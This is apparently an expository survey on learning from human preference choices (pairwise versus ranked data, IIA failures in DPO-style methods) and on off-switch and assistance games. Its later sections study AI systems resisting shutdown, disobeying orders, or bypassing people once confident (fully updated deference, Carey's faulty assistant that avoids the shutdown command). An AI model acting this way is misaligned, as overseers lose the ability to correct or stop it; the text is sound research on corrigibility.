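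Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analysed whether splitting rankings into pairs is a mistake. They assumed that people rank by the Plackett-Luce model and that the score is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, fitting the split pairs and fitting the joint likelihood both recover the right scores with enough data, but the joint likelihood needs fewer rankings. In their simulations, the difference was larger for rankings of nine than for rankings of four.

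The loss from splitting is modest. When the responses are equally good, a learner that splits needs about 6% more rankings of four responses, or 14% more rankings of nine, to reach the same precision as one that doesn't.

Zhu and colleagues also prove that good estimates don't guarantee a good language model. In one example with four possible responses, a model that always gives the response with the highest estimated score does badly no matter how much data it has. This happens because the estimated scores of responses that rarely appear in the data can be far too high. They fix this by lowering each score according to its uncertainty, and they argue that the penalty for drifting from the starting model serves a similar purpose.

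### Training on the best response or the top two

Tang and Feng's method, Ranked Choice Preference Optimization, trains the language model on a choice from a larger set without splitting it. Their first version extends DPO with the softmax rule. If S is the set of responses and y_w the best one, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{\sum_{y\in S}e^{r(x,y)}},\qquad r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

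When the labeller also names the second best, the method adds the same kind of term for her choice among the remaining responses.

The second version uses a Mallows model, in which the probability of picking a response depends only on its position in a hidden ranking. Each step down the ranking multiplies the probability by a number φ between 0 and 1. With three responses and φ = 0.5, the labeller picks the best 57% of the time, the middle one 29% and the worst 14%, however far apart they are in quality. The training loss is roughly the number of rejected responses that the model currently scores above the chosen one.

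Under DPO, the more the model's scores contradict a label, the more that label changes the model. Under the Mallows version, a label changes the model most when the scores are close and much less when they are far apart, so a wrong label on an easy comparison has little effect.

Tang and Feng generated five responses to each of about 64,000 prompts and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on them. The table shows how often the trained model beat a fixed older model on two benchmarks. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions and can correct for answer length. Arena-Hard has 500 technical problems, and Tang and Feng used two models to judge the answers.

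| Training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-corrected | Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1-mini | Arena-Hard, GPT-5-mini | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best against worst | 40.2% | 41.2% | 32.6% | 25.9% | 1.5 |
| DPO, top two split into pairs | 38.5% | 33.0% | 29.6% | – | 11.5 |
| Softmax, best of five | 48.1% | 41.3% | 35.6% | 25.1% | 3.5 |
| Softmax, top two | 47.7% | 40.1% | 35.8% | 24.9% | 3.5 |
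| Mallows, best against worst | 48.7% | 39.3% | 36.5% | 27.4% | 1.5 |
| Mallows, best of five | 51.2% | 39.2% | 36.3% | 25.4% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 53.0% | 42.0% | 37.2% | 25.8% | 3.5 |

The Mallows version with the top two beats DPO by 13 points on AlpacaEval, but by less than one point after correcting for length, so longer answers may explain most of the gain. The advantage on Arena-Hard also disappears when GPT-5-mini is the judge. The length-corrected score rose by 6 points on a second small model and fell by 2 on a third.

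Much of the improvement comes from changing the likelihood rather than from using larger sets. With the same best-against-worst pairs as DPO, the Mallows version gains 8.5 points on AlpacaEval. Naming the top three or four responses out of five did no better on that benchmark than naming the top two, perhaps because the order of the weaker responses is mostly noise.

Splitting the top two into pairs did worst and took by far the longest. The poor results may come from overfitting to related pairs, as with InstructGPT, or from the many close comparisons in the split data, whereas plain DPO trains only on the pair with the widest gap for each prompt.

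A single reward model supplied all the rankings in these experiments, so the experiments don't show how well people can pick the top two responses or what happens when labellers disagree.

### When extra good answers make good answers lose

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that disagreement among people can reverse the training signal. This happens because the softmax rule assumes IIA, which fails here as it did in the example with the second bus.

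Suppose 60% of people like one kind of answer and 40% like another, and nobody cares which answer of their favourite kind they get. If labellers see one answer of each kind, 60% pick the popular kind. The reward model then correctly scores it higher, by ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41.

Now the developer adds a second answer of the popular kind. The 60% split evenly between the two, so the shares are 30%, 30% and 40%. To match these shares, the softmax rule must score the unpopular answer highest, by a margin of ln(0.4/0.3), or about 0.29, over each of the others.

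That gap is small, but training can amplify it. If the starting model gives popular answers 80% of the time and β is 0.1, the formula for the trained model gives 99.6% with the correct scores and 18% with the wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues prove when this happens for sets of responses that the starting model generates. Among the sets that contain both kinds, the reward model favours whichever kind people pick more often than it appears. In a mixed pair, each kind always makes up half the set, so any majority wins. Larger sets demand a larger majority. If 80% of the starting model's answers are of the popular kind, the share of people who have to like it is:

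| Responses shown | Support needed |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 66% |
| 5 | 70% |
| 10 | 78% |

A better starting model therefore makes the problem worse, because good answers compete with each other more often. The same result holds for DPO.

To test this on real text, Xu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. GPT-3.5 tended to answer in a few words, while GPT-4 added some background. GPT-4 also simulated the labellers, who wanted a short answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. A reward model trained on pairs matched about 70% of new choices. Another, trained on sets with one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, matched fewer than half and tended to score the short answers higher. As before, the short answer got 30% of the picks, while the three informative answers split the other 70% and got about 23% each. The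 paper reports similar results for other questions, but the labellers were simulated and had only two preferences.

### Methods that fail even with pairs

Inclusive learning is meant to produce a model that reflects the range of people's preferences. It scores each response by its log-probability, without comparing that to the log-probability under the starting model. If 60% of people prefer one text to another, the model should write the first 1.5 times as often as the second.

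But one idea can have many more wordings than another. In Xu and colleagues' example, the popular answer has 10 wordings and the unpopular one has 100. If each wording of the popular answer is 1.5 times as likely as each wording of the unpopular one, the model gives the popular answer only 15/115, or 13%, of the time. Xu and colleagues prove a similar failure for sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC), which also scores responses by their own probabilities. Both methods should favour long answers, which have more possible wordings.

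DPO avoids this when it learns from pairs because its score is relative to the starting model, which already spreads its probability over all the wordings. Some later methods, including SimPO and ORPO, leave the starting model out of the score. SimPO divides the log-probability by the length of the response, which should reduce the bias towards ideas with many wordings. However, Xu and colleagues' proofs don't cover SimPO or ORPO.

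### Does splitting the choice help?

Xu and colleagues suggest that splitting choices from larger sets into pairs might be more robust. That depends on what the labellers provide. This table gives the fitted odds for the example with two popular answers and one unpopular one, where the correct odds are 3 to 2.

| Labellers give | Likelihood | Popular against unpopular |
|---|---|---|
| The better of two | Logistic | 3 to 2 |
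| The best of three | Softmax | 3 to 4 |
| The best of three | Split into two wins | 3 to 4 |
| A ranking of three | Split into three pairs | 3 to 2 |
| A ranking of three | Plackett-Luce | 2 to 1 |

Splitting a single pick into pairwise comparisons doesn't help. Someone who likes the popular kind of answer picks one of the two that are offered, and the data don't record that she also preferred the other to the unpopular answer. A full ranking records this, so InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs gets the right odds here.

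The joint Plackett-Luce likelihood, which Zhu and colleagues found more efficient, gets the order right in this case but exaggerates the gap. It can also get the order wrong. If labellers rank one popular answer and four versions of the unpopular one, it puts the unpopular answer slightly ahead, while splitting the rankings into pairs still puts the popular answer ahead by 3 to 2. A developer who expects labellers to disagree and responses to repeat each other may reasonably accept the small loss of efficiency from splitting.

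Tang and Feng's method has the same problem. Its softmax version for a single best response uses the same loss as the extended DPO that Xu and colleagues prove can fail. In the three-answer example, the Mallows version also ranks the unpopular answer first, whether it learns from the best answer or from the top two.

In this example, near-copies don't change the scores when people compare pairs, because there are only two kinds of answer. With three kinds, they can change the scores even when people only compare pairs, as in the example with descriptions of Paris. Procaccia and colleagues require their solution to keep every response's score the same when a copy is added. This is stricter than the usual standard in voting theory, which requires only that the winner stay the same.

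*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) instead proposes replacing the reward model with a rule from voting theory. A maximal lottery is a mix of responses that no other response would beat, on average, in head-to-head votes. In a simulation with synthetic preferences and two responses, standard training almost always produced the response that the majority preferred. When the researchers added a third response, standard training almost always produced the less popular of the original two. The maximal lottery produced the majority's choice both times. IIA in this test is a property of the trained model's output, not of how people choose.

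### Ties, "both bad" and several picks

Labellers can't always say which of two responses is better. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) describes a method that combines several labellers' answers, giving more weight to reliable ones, and estimates whether each pair is a tie. The method then leaves predicted ties out of training, which requires a strict winner for each pair. Omitting them could distort the scores, depending on whether Davidson's model of ties or Rao and Kupper's is right.

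The logistic rule can't use the extra information that a "both bad" button would collect. Choices don't fix the overall level of the scores, so a reward model trained on pairs has no score below which a response counts as bad. OpenAI set a zero point for InstructGPT's reward model afterwards, by shifting the scores so that answers written by its labellers averaged 0. Without a reference like this, a developer who records "both bad" as a tie treats two bad answers the same way as two equally good ones.

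One way to use the "both bad" button is to label each response separately, as in the threshold model. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, one of the methods in Raheja and Pochhi's survey, needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each response, so a "both bad" answer would become two "bad" labels. In Tang and Feng's tests, this method won 30% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, while DPO won 40%. However, they had no human "both bad" answers to train it on.

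None of these formats lets a labeller say that two responses are good in different ways. Benavoli and colleagues object that preference data for language models are based on the assumption that a single best answer always exists. Nobody appears to have trained a language model by fitting several hidden utilities to choices of several responses, the way ChoiceGP fits them to choices of cupcakes and laptops.

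Some recent work comes close to this problem. *From Weights to Words* (2026) scores responses on several dimensions, but fits a separate logistic model to each, using pairwise judgments from a language model. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses more than one hidden ranking, but the choices come from language models forced to pick one of two items. The researchers ask each question with the items in both orders and with several wordings, which helps separate preferences from position bias.

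Computing the Pareto likelihood would be manageable for sets of about five responses, but using the result is harder. The formula for the trained model requires one score per response, so someone still has to decide how much brevity to give up for thoroughness. InstructGPT's labellers already answered 11 yes-or-no questions about responses, such as whether they gave harmful advice, and rated overall quality from 1 to 7. However, its reward model's loss used only the labellers' comparisons between responses.

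### The case for pairs

Pairs have lasted because a labeller has to read only two responses and a user can choose with one click during an ordinary conversation. A pair also has no third response to divide the votes, so the failures that IIA causes in larger sets can't arise within a single question. Xu and colleagues accept that the flaw is "not pronounced" when pairs are combined with a reward model, as is usual.

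Saha and Gopalan's theorem suggests that asking for the best of a larger set may not save much effort either. Tang and Feng's results suggest that developers can improve on DPO without collecting new data. With GPT-5-mini as the judge, the Mallows version trained on plain pairs was the best of all their methods, although its lead over DPO was within the margin of error.

Full rankings are the strongest alternative. A labeller who ranks nine responses provides about as much information as 12 separate pairwise comparisons, which would require reading 24 responses. This assumes that she ranks the last few as carefully as the first, which is doubtful for nine long answers. Rankings of three or four responses still reduce the reading, though by less, and they also provide the information about correlated tastes and mixed populations that pairwise comparisons leave out.

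## When an assistant should ask instead of act

An assistant that orders cupcakes for Alice can learn from her past choices but may still be unsure what she wants. Its posterior over her utilities gives a best guess of how much she values each cupcake and a measure of how far off that guess could be. The assistant can choose a cupcake using only the best guesses, but it also needs the uncertainty to decide whether to check with Alice first.

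### The assistance game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models the choice between asking and acting as a game between a person and a robot. The robot's only goal is to maximise the person's utility, which it doesn't know. It can carry out its plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for her to either allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once represents any way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch.

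Waiting can help only because the person's decision depends on how good the plan is. If lightning were equally likely to switch off the robot whether the plan was good or bad, the expected value of waiting would be a weighted average of the plan's value and zero, which is never more than the larger of the two.

The original game doesn't explain where the robot's beliefs come from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulated it as a game in which chance sets the hidden utility. Benavoli and colleagues object that its irrational person always minimises her own utility, which is unrealistic. In their version, the assistant learns from choices:

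1. Alice has a utility function that the assistant can't see.
2. She gives the assistant a record of her choices, some of which are mistakes.
3. The assistant computes a posterior and picks a new option to compare with the status quo, such as her usual order.
4. It orders the new option, keeps the usual order, or asks Alice.
5. If it asks, she compares the two options, again with random error, and gets the one she picks.

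Economists call this a signalling game, because one player has private information and sends a message about it. Alice generally has no reason to send a false record, since the assistant's only goal is to raise her utility.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose Alice's usual order has a utility of 0, and the assistant's posterior for a new recipe is normal with mean m and standard deviation s. When she compares the two, each option's score contains normal noise of size σ, as in the probit model. Ordering the recipe is worth m on average, and keeping the usual order is worth 0. Asking is worth

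$$m\,\Phi\left(\frac{m}{t}\right)+\frac{s^2}{t}\,\phi\left(\frac{m}{t}\right),\qquad t^2=s^2+2\sigma^2$$

Here φ is the normal density, and Φ(m/t) is the probability that Alice approves the recipe. The first term is the value of asking if her approval were unrelated to the recipe's quality. The second is the value added because she is more likely to approve a good recipe than a bad one.

Here are two recipes, with σ = 1:

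| Recipe | m | s | Value of ordering it | Value of asking | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 0.2 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.76 | Ask |
| Familiar | 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.80 | Order |

The unfamiliar recipe is only slightly better than Alice's usual order on average, but it could be much better or much worse, and she could often tell which. Her judgment accounts for 0.65 of the 0.76. The familiar recipe is better than her usual order with 98% probability, but if the assistant asked, she would turn it down 25% of the time, mostly by mistake.

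With a mean of 1 and the same noise, asking becomes worthwhile once s exceeds about 1.3. If Alice never made mistakes, asking would be barely worthwhile for the familiar recipe too, with a value of 1.004.

### Certain or uncertain, reliable or fallible

Benavoli and colleagues prove a general result with four cases:

| | Assistant is certain of her utilities | Assistant is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
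| **Alice never errs** | Asking is as good as the best alternative | Asking is always optimal |
| **Alice sometimes errs** | Asking is never optimal | Asking is optimal if the formula gives it the highest value |

If Alice always picks the better option, asking her can't do worse than acting. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to be worth 3 or −1 to her, and her usual order is worth 0. Ordering the recipe without asking is worth 1 on average. Asking is worth 1.5, because she would accept the recipe if it's worth 3 and keep her usual order if it's worth −1.

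If the assistant is certain which option is better and Alice sometimes errs, asking her can only replace the better option with the worse one. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car whose only passenger is a toddler on her way to preschool. The car knows fairly well what it should do, and the toddler's judgment is poor, so the car shouldn't offer her an off switch.

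These results assume that asking carries no penalty. If each question does carry one, an assistant that is certain of Alice's preferences never asks. Even if Alice never errs, asking would only tie with acting, and the penalty makes acting better. An uncertain assistant asks only if the benefit exceeds the penalty. That benefit is 0.56 for the unfamiliar recipe, but only 0.004 for the familiar recipe if Alice never errs. Benavoli and colleagues make the penalty proportional to the size of the status quo's utility, which is zero in this example, so a fixed penalty is more sensible here.

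They conclude that people who want to keep their supervisory role shouldn't penalise an assistant for asking questions. But questions take Alice's time, and an assistant that ignored this would ask her about recipes even when her answer hardly matters.

The assistant also has to decide which recipe to suggest. Benavoli and colleagues compare several strategies, including a "corporate" one that suggests whatever the person is most likely to accept. Suppose one recipe has m = 0.5 and s = 0.1, and another has m = 0.6 and s = 2. The corporate strategy suggests the first, because Alice would accept it with probability 0.64 and the second with probability 0.60. But asking about the second is worth about three times as much (0.99 against 0.32). Benavoli and colleagues note that the corporate strategy leads to many rounds of messages, which would suit a company that charges by use.

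### Why a single best guess never asks

An assistant that keeps only a point estimate of each utility can't represent the possibility that its estimate is wrong, so it behaves as if s were zero. Even if it estimates that a recipe is worth just 0.1, it values asking at 0.05 and orders the recipe.

Benavoli and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulated people. For each one, they drew a utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy preferences from it, and had the assistant decide what to do. They computed the assistant's beliefs in four ways: a point estimate, two normal approximations to the posterior, and sampling from the full skewed posterior. With the point estimate, the assistant never asked a question. With the other three methods, it sometimes asked, and it made similar decisions under all three.

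The first result follows from the proof. The second is more informative, because it suggests an approximation to the posterior that takes little compute may be good enough. The simulation counted decisions, though, and didn't measure how much the questions benefited people.

Benavoli and colleagues advise against building assistants on neural networks that give only point predictions. A standard reward model, which gives each response a single score, has this limitation. The advice wouldn't apply to a network that also estimated how wrong its score might be.

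### Too little uncertainty, or too much

An assistant must be uncertain about a fallible person's preferences to have reason to defer to them, but uncertainty alone isn't enough. The amount of uncertainty also has to be right, so flaws in the likelihoods matter more for deciding whether to defer than for ranking options.

The pairwise likelihood makes the error bars too narrow by a factor of about 2.2 when Alice picks from ten equally good options. Suppose the correct posterior for a recipe has m = 1 and s = 2. Asking is worth 1.26, so the assistant should ask. A learner that uses the pairwise likelihood has s = 0.89, so it calculates the value of asking as 0.88 and orders the recipe. Under the correct posterior, the recipe has a 31% chance of being worse than Alice's usual order.

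A developer can't solve this by making the assistant as uncertain as possible. If s is really 0.5 and the developer sets it to 2, the assistant estimates that asking about the familiar recipe is worth 1.26, but it gets 0.80, less than the 1 it would have got by ordering. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior. Excess uncertainty reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

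This drawback may still be worth accepting when a mistake would be very harmful. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, an earlier version of their paper, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) propose looking for priors that favour deferring in high-stakes uses.

### When the assistant has little left to learn

As the assistant sees more choices, s shrinks and it asks less often. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a related case in which a person gives orders and a robot infers her preferences from them. In the paper's simulations, the robot obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best for her. The paper also proves that such a robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model of her is correct. The more erratic the person, the more the robot can eventually improve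 on her orders, but the longer it takes to learn what she wants.

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, see this as a serious flaw in using uncertainty to keep AI systems under control, and call it the problem of fully updated deference. An advanced AI could refuse to let people switch it off, learn everything it can about their preferences, and then act on its conclusions. Once it has learned all it can, it has no reason to defer to them. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist being switched off now.

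Suppose Alice has a 90% chance of correctly judging whether the recipe is worth 3 or −1. Asking her is then worth 1.3. If the assistant could instead learn the recipe's value for certain by watching her, and then decide for itself, that would be worth 1.5. The assistant therefore has an incentive to bypass her, as long as watching reduces the value by less than 0.2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged this limitation in their original paper, where the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. *The Veto Variable* (2026) likewise lists the absence of other sources as a condition for deference, alongside well-calibrated uncertainty and a sufficiently rational person.

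*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) contains an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch paper. Russell replies that the AI could become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior gave no probability to people's real preferences. With a broad prior, it would keep learning, act cautiously and ask permission. Even if the prior excluded people's real preferences but included ones that were 0.1% different, he argues, people would still get at least 99.9% of the possible benefit.

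Yudkowsky answers that an AI stops gathering evidence when more evidence isn't worth gathering, which can happen long before it is certain. It then maximises its average estimate of human utility, and he expects that, under any learning rule anyone can currently write down, this average will be far from what people value.

Russell's 99.9% figure holds only if the error is small for every complete outcome. In the earlier example with a waiting room and a queue, a small error per step led to the worst possible result, because the error accumulated while the agent stayed in the queue.

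The two sides mainly disagree about whether an assistant could have a wrong model that no evidence would correct. If its model is sound, Alice should want it to ask less over time. But choices alone can't separate her values from her errors, so the assistant has to start with assumptions about both, and more choices may not reveal that those assumptions are wrong. The assistant's uncertainty about her utilities therefore gives her some protection while it is learning, but much less if its method of learning is mistaken.

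### Confident and mistaken

The learner that ignored where the baker put the lemon and vanilla cupcakes made a simple mistake of this kind and became almost certain of the wrong preference. An assistant with the same beliefs would switch Alice's order from lemon to vanilla without asking.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how much harm this kind of confidence can do. In its example, an assistant chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The assistant has a 10% chance of containing a programming error that reverses a sign in its reward function. The faulty version assigns the risky action a value of either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever the person says, and loses 50 in 5% of all cases. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, the average result is −1.05.

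An off switch doesn't help if the assistant decides whether to obey it, because the faulty version believes that continuing is always better. The earlier guarantees don't apply here because they assume the assistant has the correct posterior.

If the programmers instead force the assistant to obey a shutdown command, the person can tell it to take the safe action and shut it down if it disobeys. That gives 1 when the assistant works and 0 when it is faulty, for an average of 0.9. But a faulty assistant may find a way to avoid receiving the command. Rewarding the assistant heavily for shutting down doesn't solve this, because a working assistant would then shut down too. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module that programmers can verify even if the rest of the system contains errors.

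Milli and colleagues suggest two ways to make a learner less vulnerable to a wrong model. The first is to include more features than it probably needs. In their analysis, a robot with missing features obeys less than it should, whereas extra features make it obey more. The second is to check its early behaviour. A robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate should almost always follow a person's first order. If it would disobey that order, its model is probably missing something and it should fall back on obeying.

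Carey points out that a fault can also make checks like this fail. He considers a robot that follows orders for a while and takes over only if it can predict them accurately. If the robot mistakenly records a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect, and it may then take the bad action every time.

### Ranking shutdown above the task

Another approach to making an AI accept shutdown doesn't rely on uncertainty. Benavoli and colleagues first consider giving the assistant a fixed bonus for obeying a shutdown command. If the bonus is 10 and each task is worth 3, obeying is worth more than finishing three tasks but less than finishing four. No fixed bonus is always enough, because the number of tasks has no limit.

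They therefore rank the two goals, so that the assistant first compares plans by whether they follow the shutdown instruction and uses Alice's other preferences only to break ties. It can still use the formula for asking when it breaks ties. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also ranks separate safety goals above the task. It proves that no agent maximising a single stream of rewards can satisfy five standard requirements for accepting correction in every environment of a broad class.

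A ranking works well for a clear instruction such as "shut down". Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to apply to vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so an assistant that put "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive.

### When Alice can't compare the options

All the calculations so far give each option a single utility. Suppose instead that Alice cares about both taste and softness. Her usual order is the airy cupcake, with (taste, softness) utilities of (0, 3). The assistant is considering an improved rich one, with utilities of (3.1, 0.1), so neither cupcake dominates the other.

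As in the earlier example, Alice picks the rich cupcake 57% of the time when she has to choose one, and its average utility is 0.1 higher. Suppose an assistant is certain of these averages and treats her reversals as errors. It then values ordering the rich cupcake at 0.1 and asking her at only 0.057, so it changes her order without asking, even though she has never misjudged either quality.

Benavoli and colleagues let Alice say that she can't compare two options, and have the assistant learn both utilities. The assistant then compares the results of its actions by dominance. If it asks, she accepts the new cupcake only if it is better on both utilities, and otherwise keeps her usual one. They prove that if she makes no errors, neither acting nor doing nothing ever dominates asking, whether or not the assistant is certain. If she does make errors, the results again resemble those for a single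 utility. A certain assistant has no reason to ask, and an uncertain one has a reason in some cases but not in others.

The guarantee is weaker than with one utility, where asking an error-free person was always optimal. Here, ordering the rich cupcake gives (3.1, 0.1), while asking leaves Alice with (0, 3), so neither action is dominated. Benavoli and colleagues say that the assistant remains undecided in such cases and takes no action. A developer who wants it to ask would have to add a rule. Benavoli and colleagues also expect an assistant with several utilities to ask more often, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

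The result is different if Alice has one utility but can't notice small differences. Benavoli and colleagues let her say that she can't tell two cupcakes apart, and give that answer a small penalty for being imprecise. An assistant that is certain of her utilities then has a reason not to ask when the gap is too small for her to notice, but loses nothing by asking when it is larger. With ordinary random noise, it would have a reason not to ask in either case, because she might pick the wrong cupcake however large the gap.
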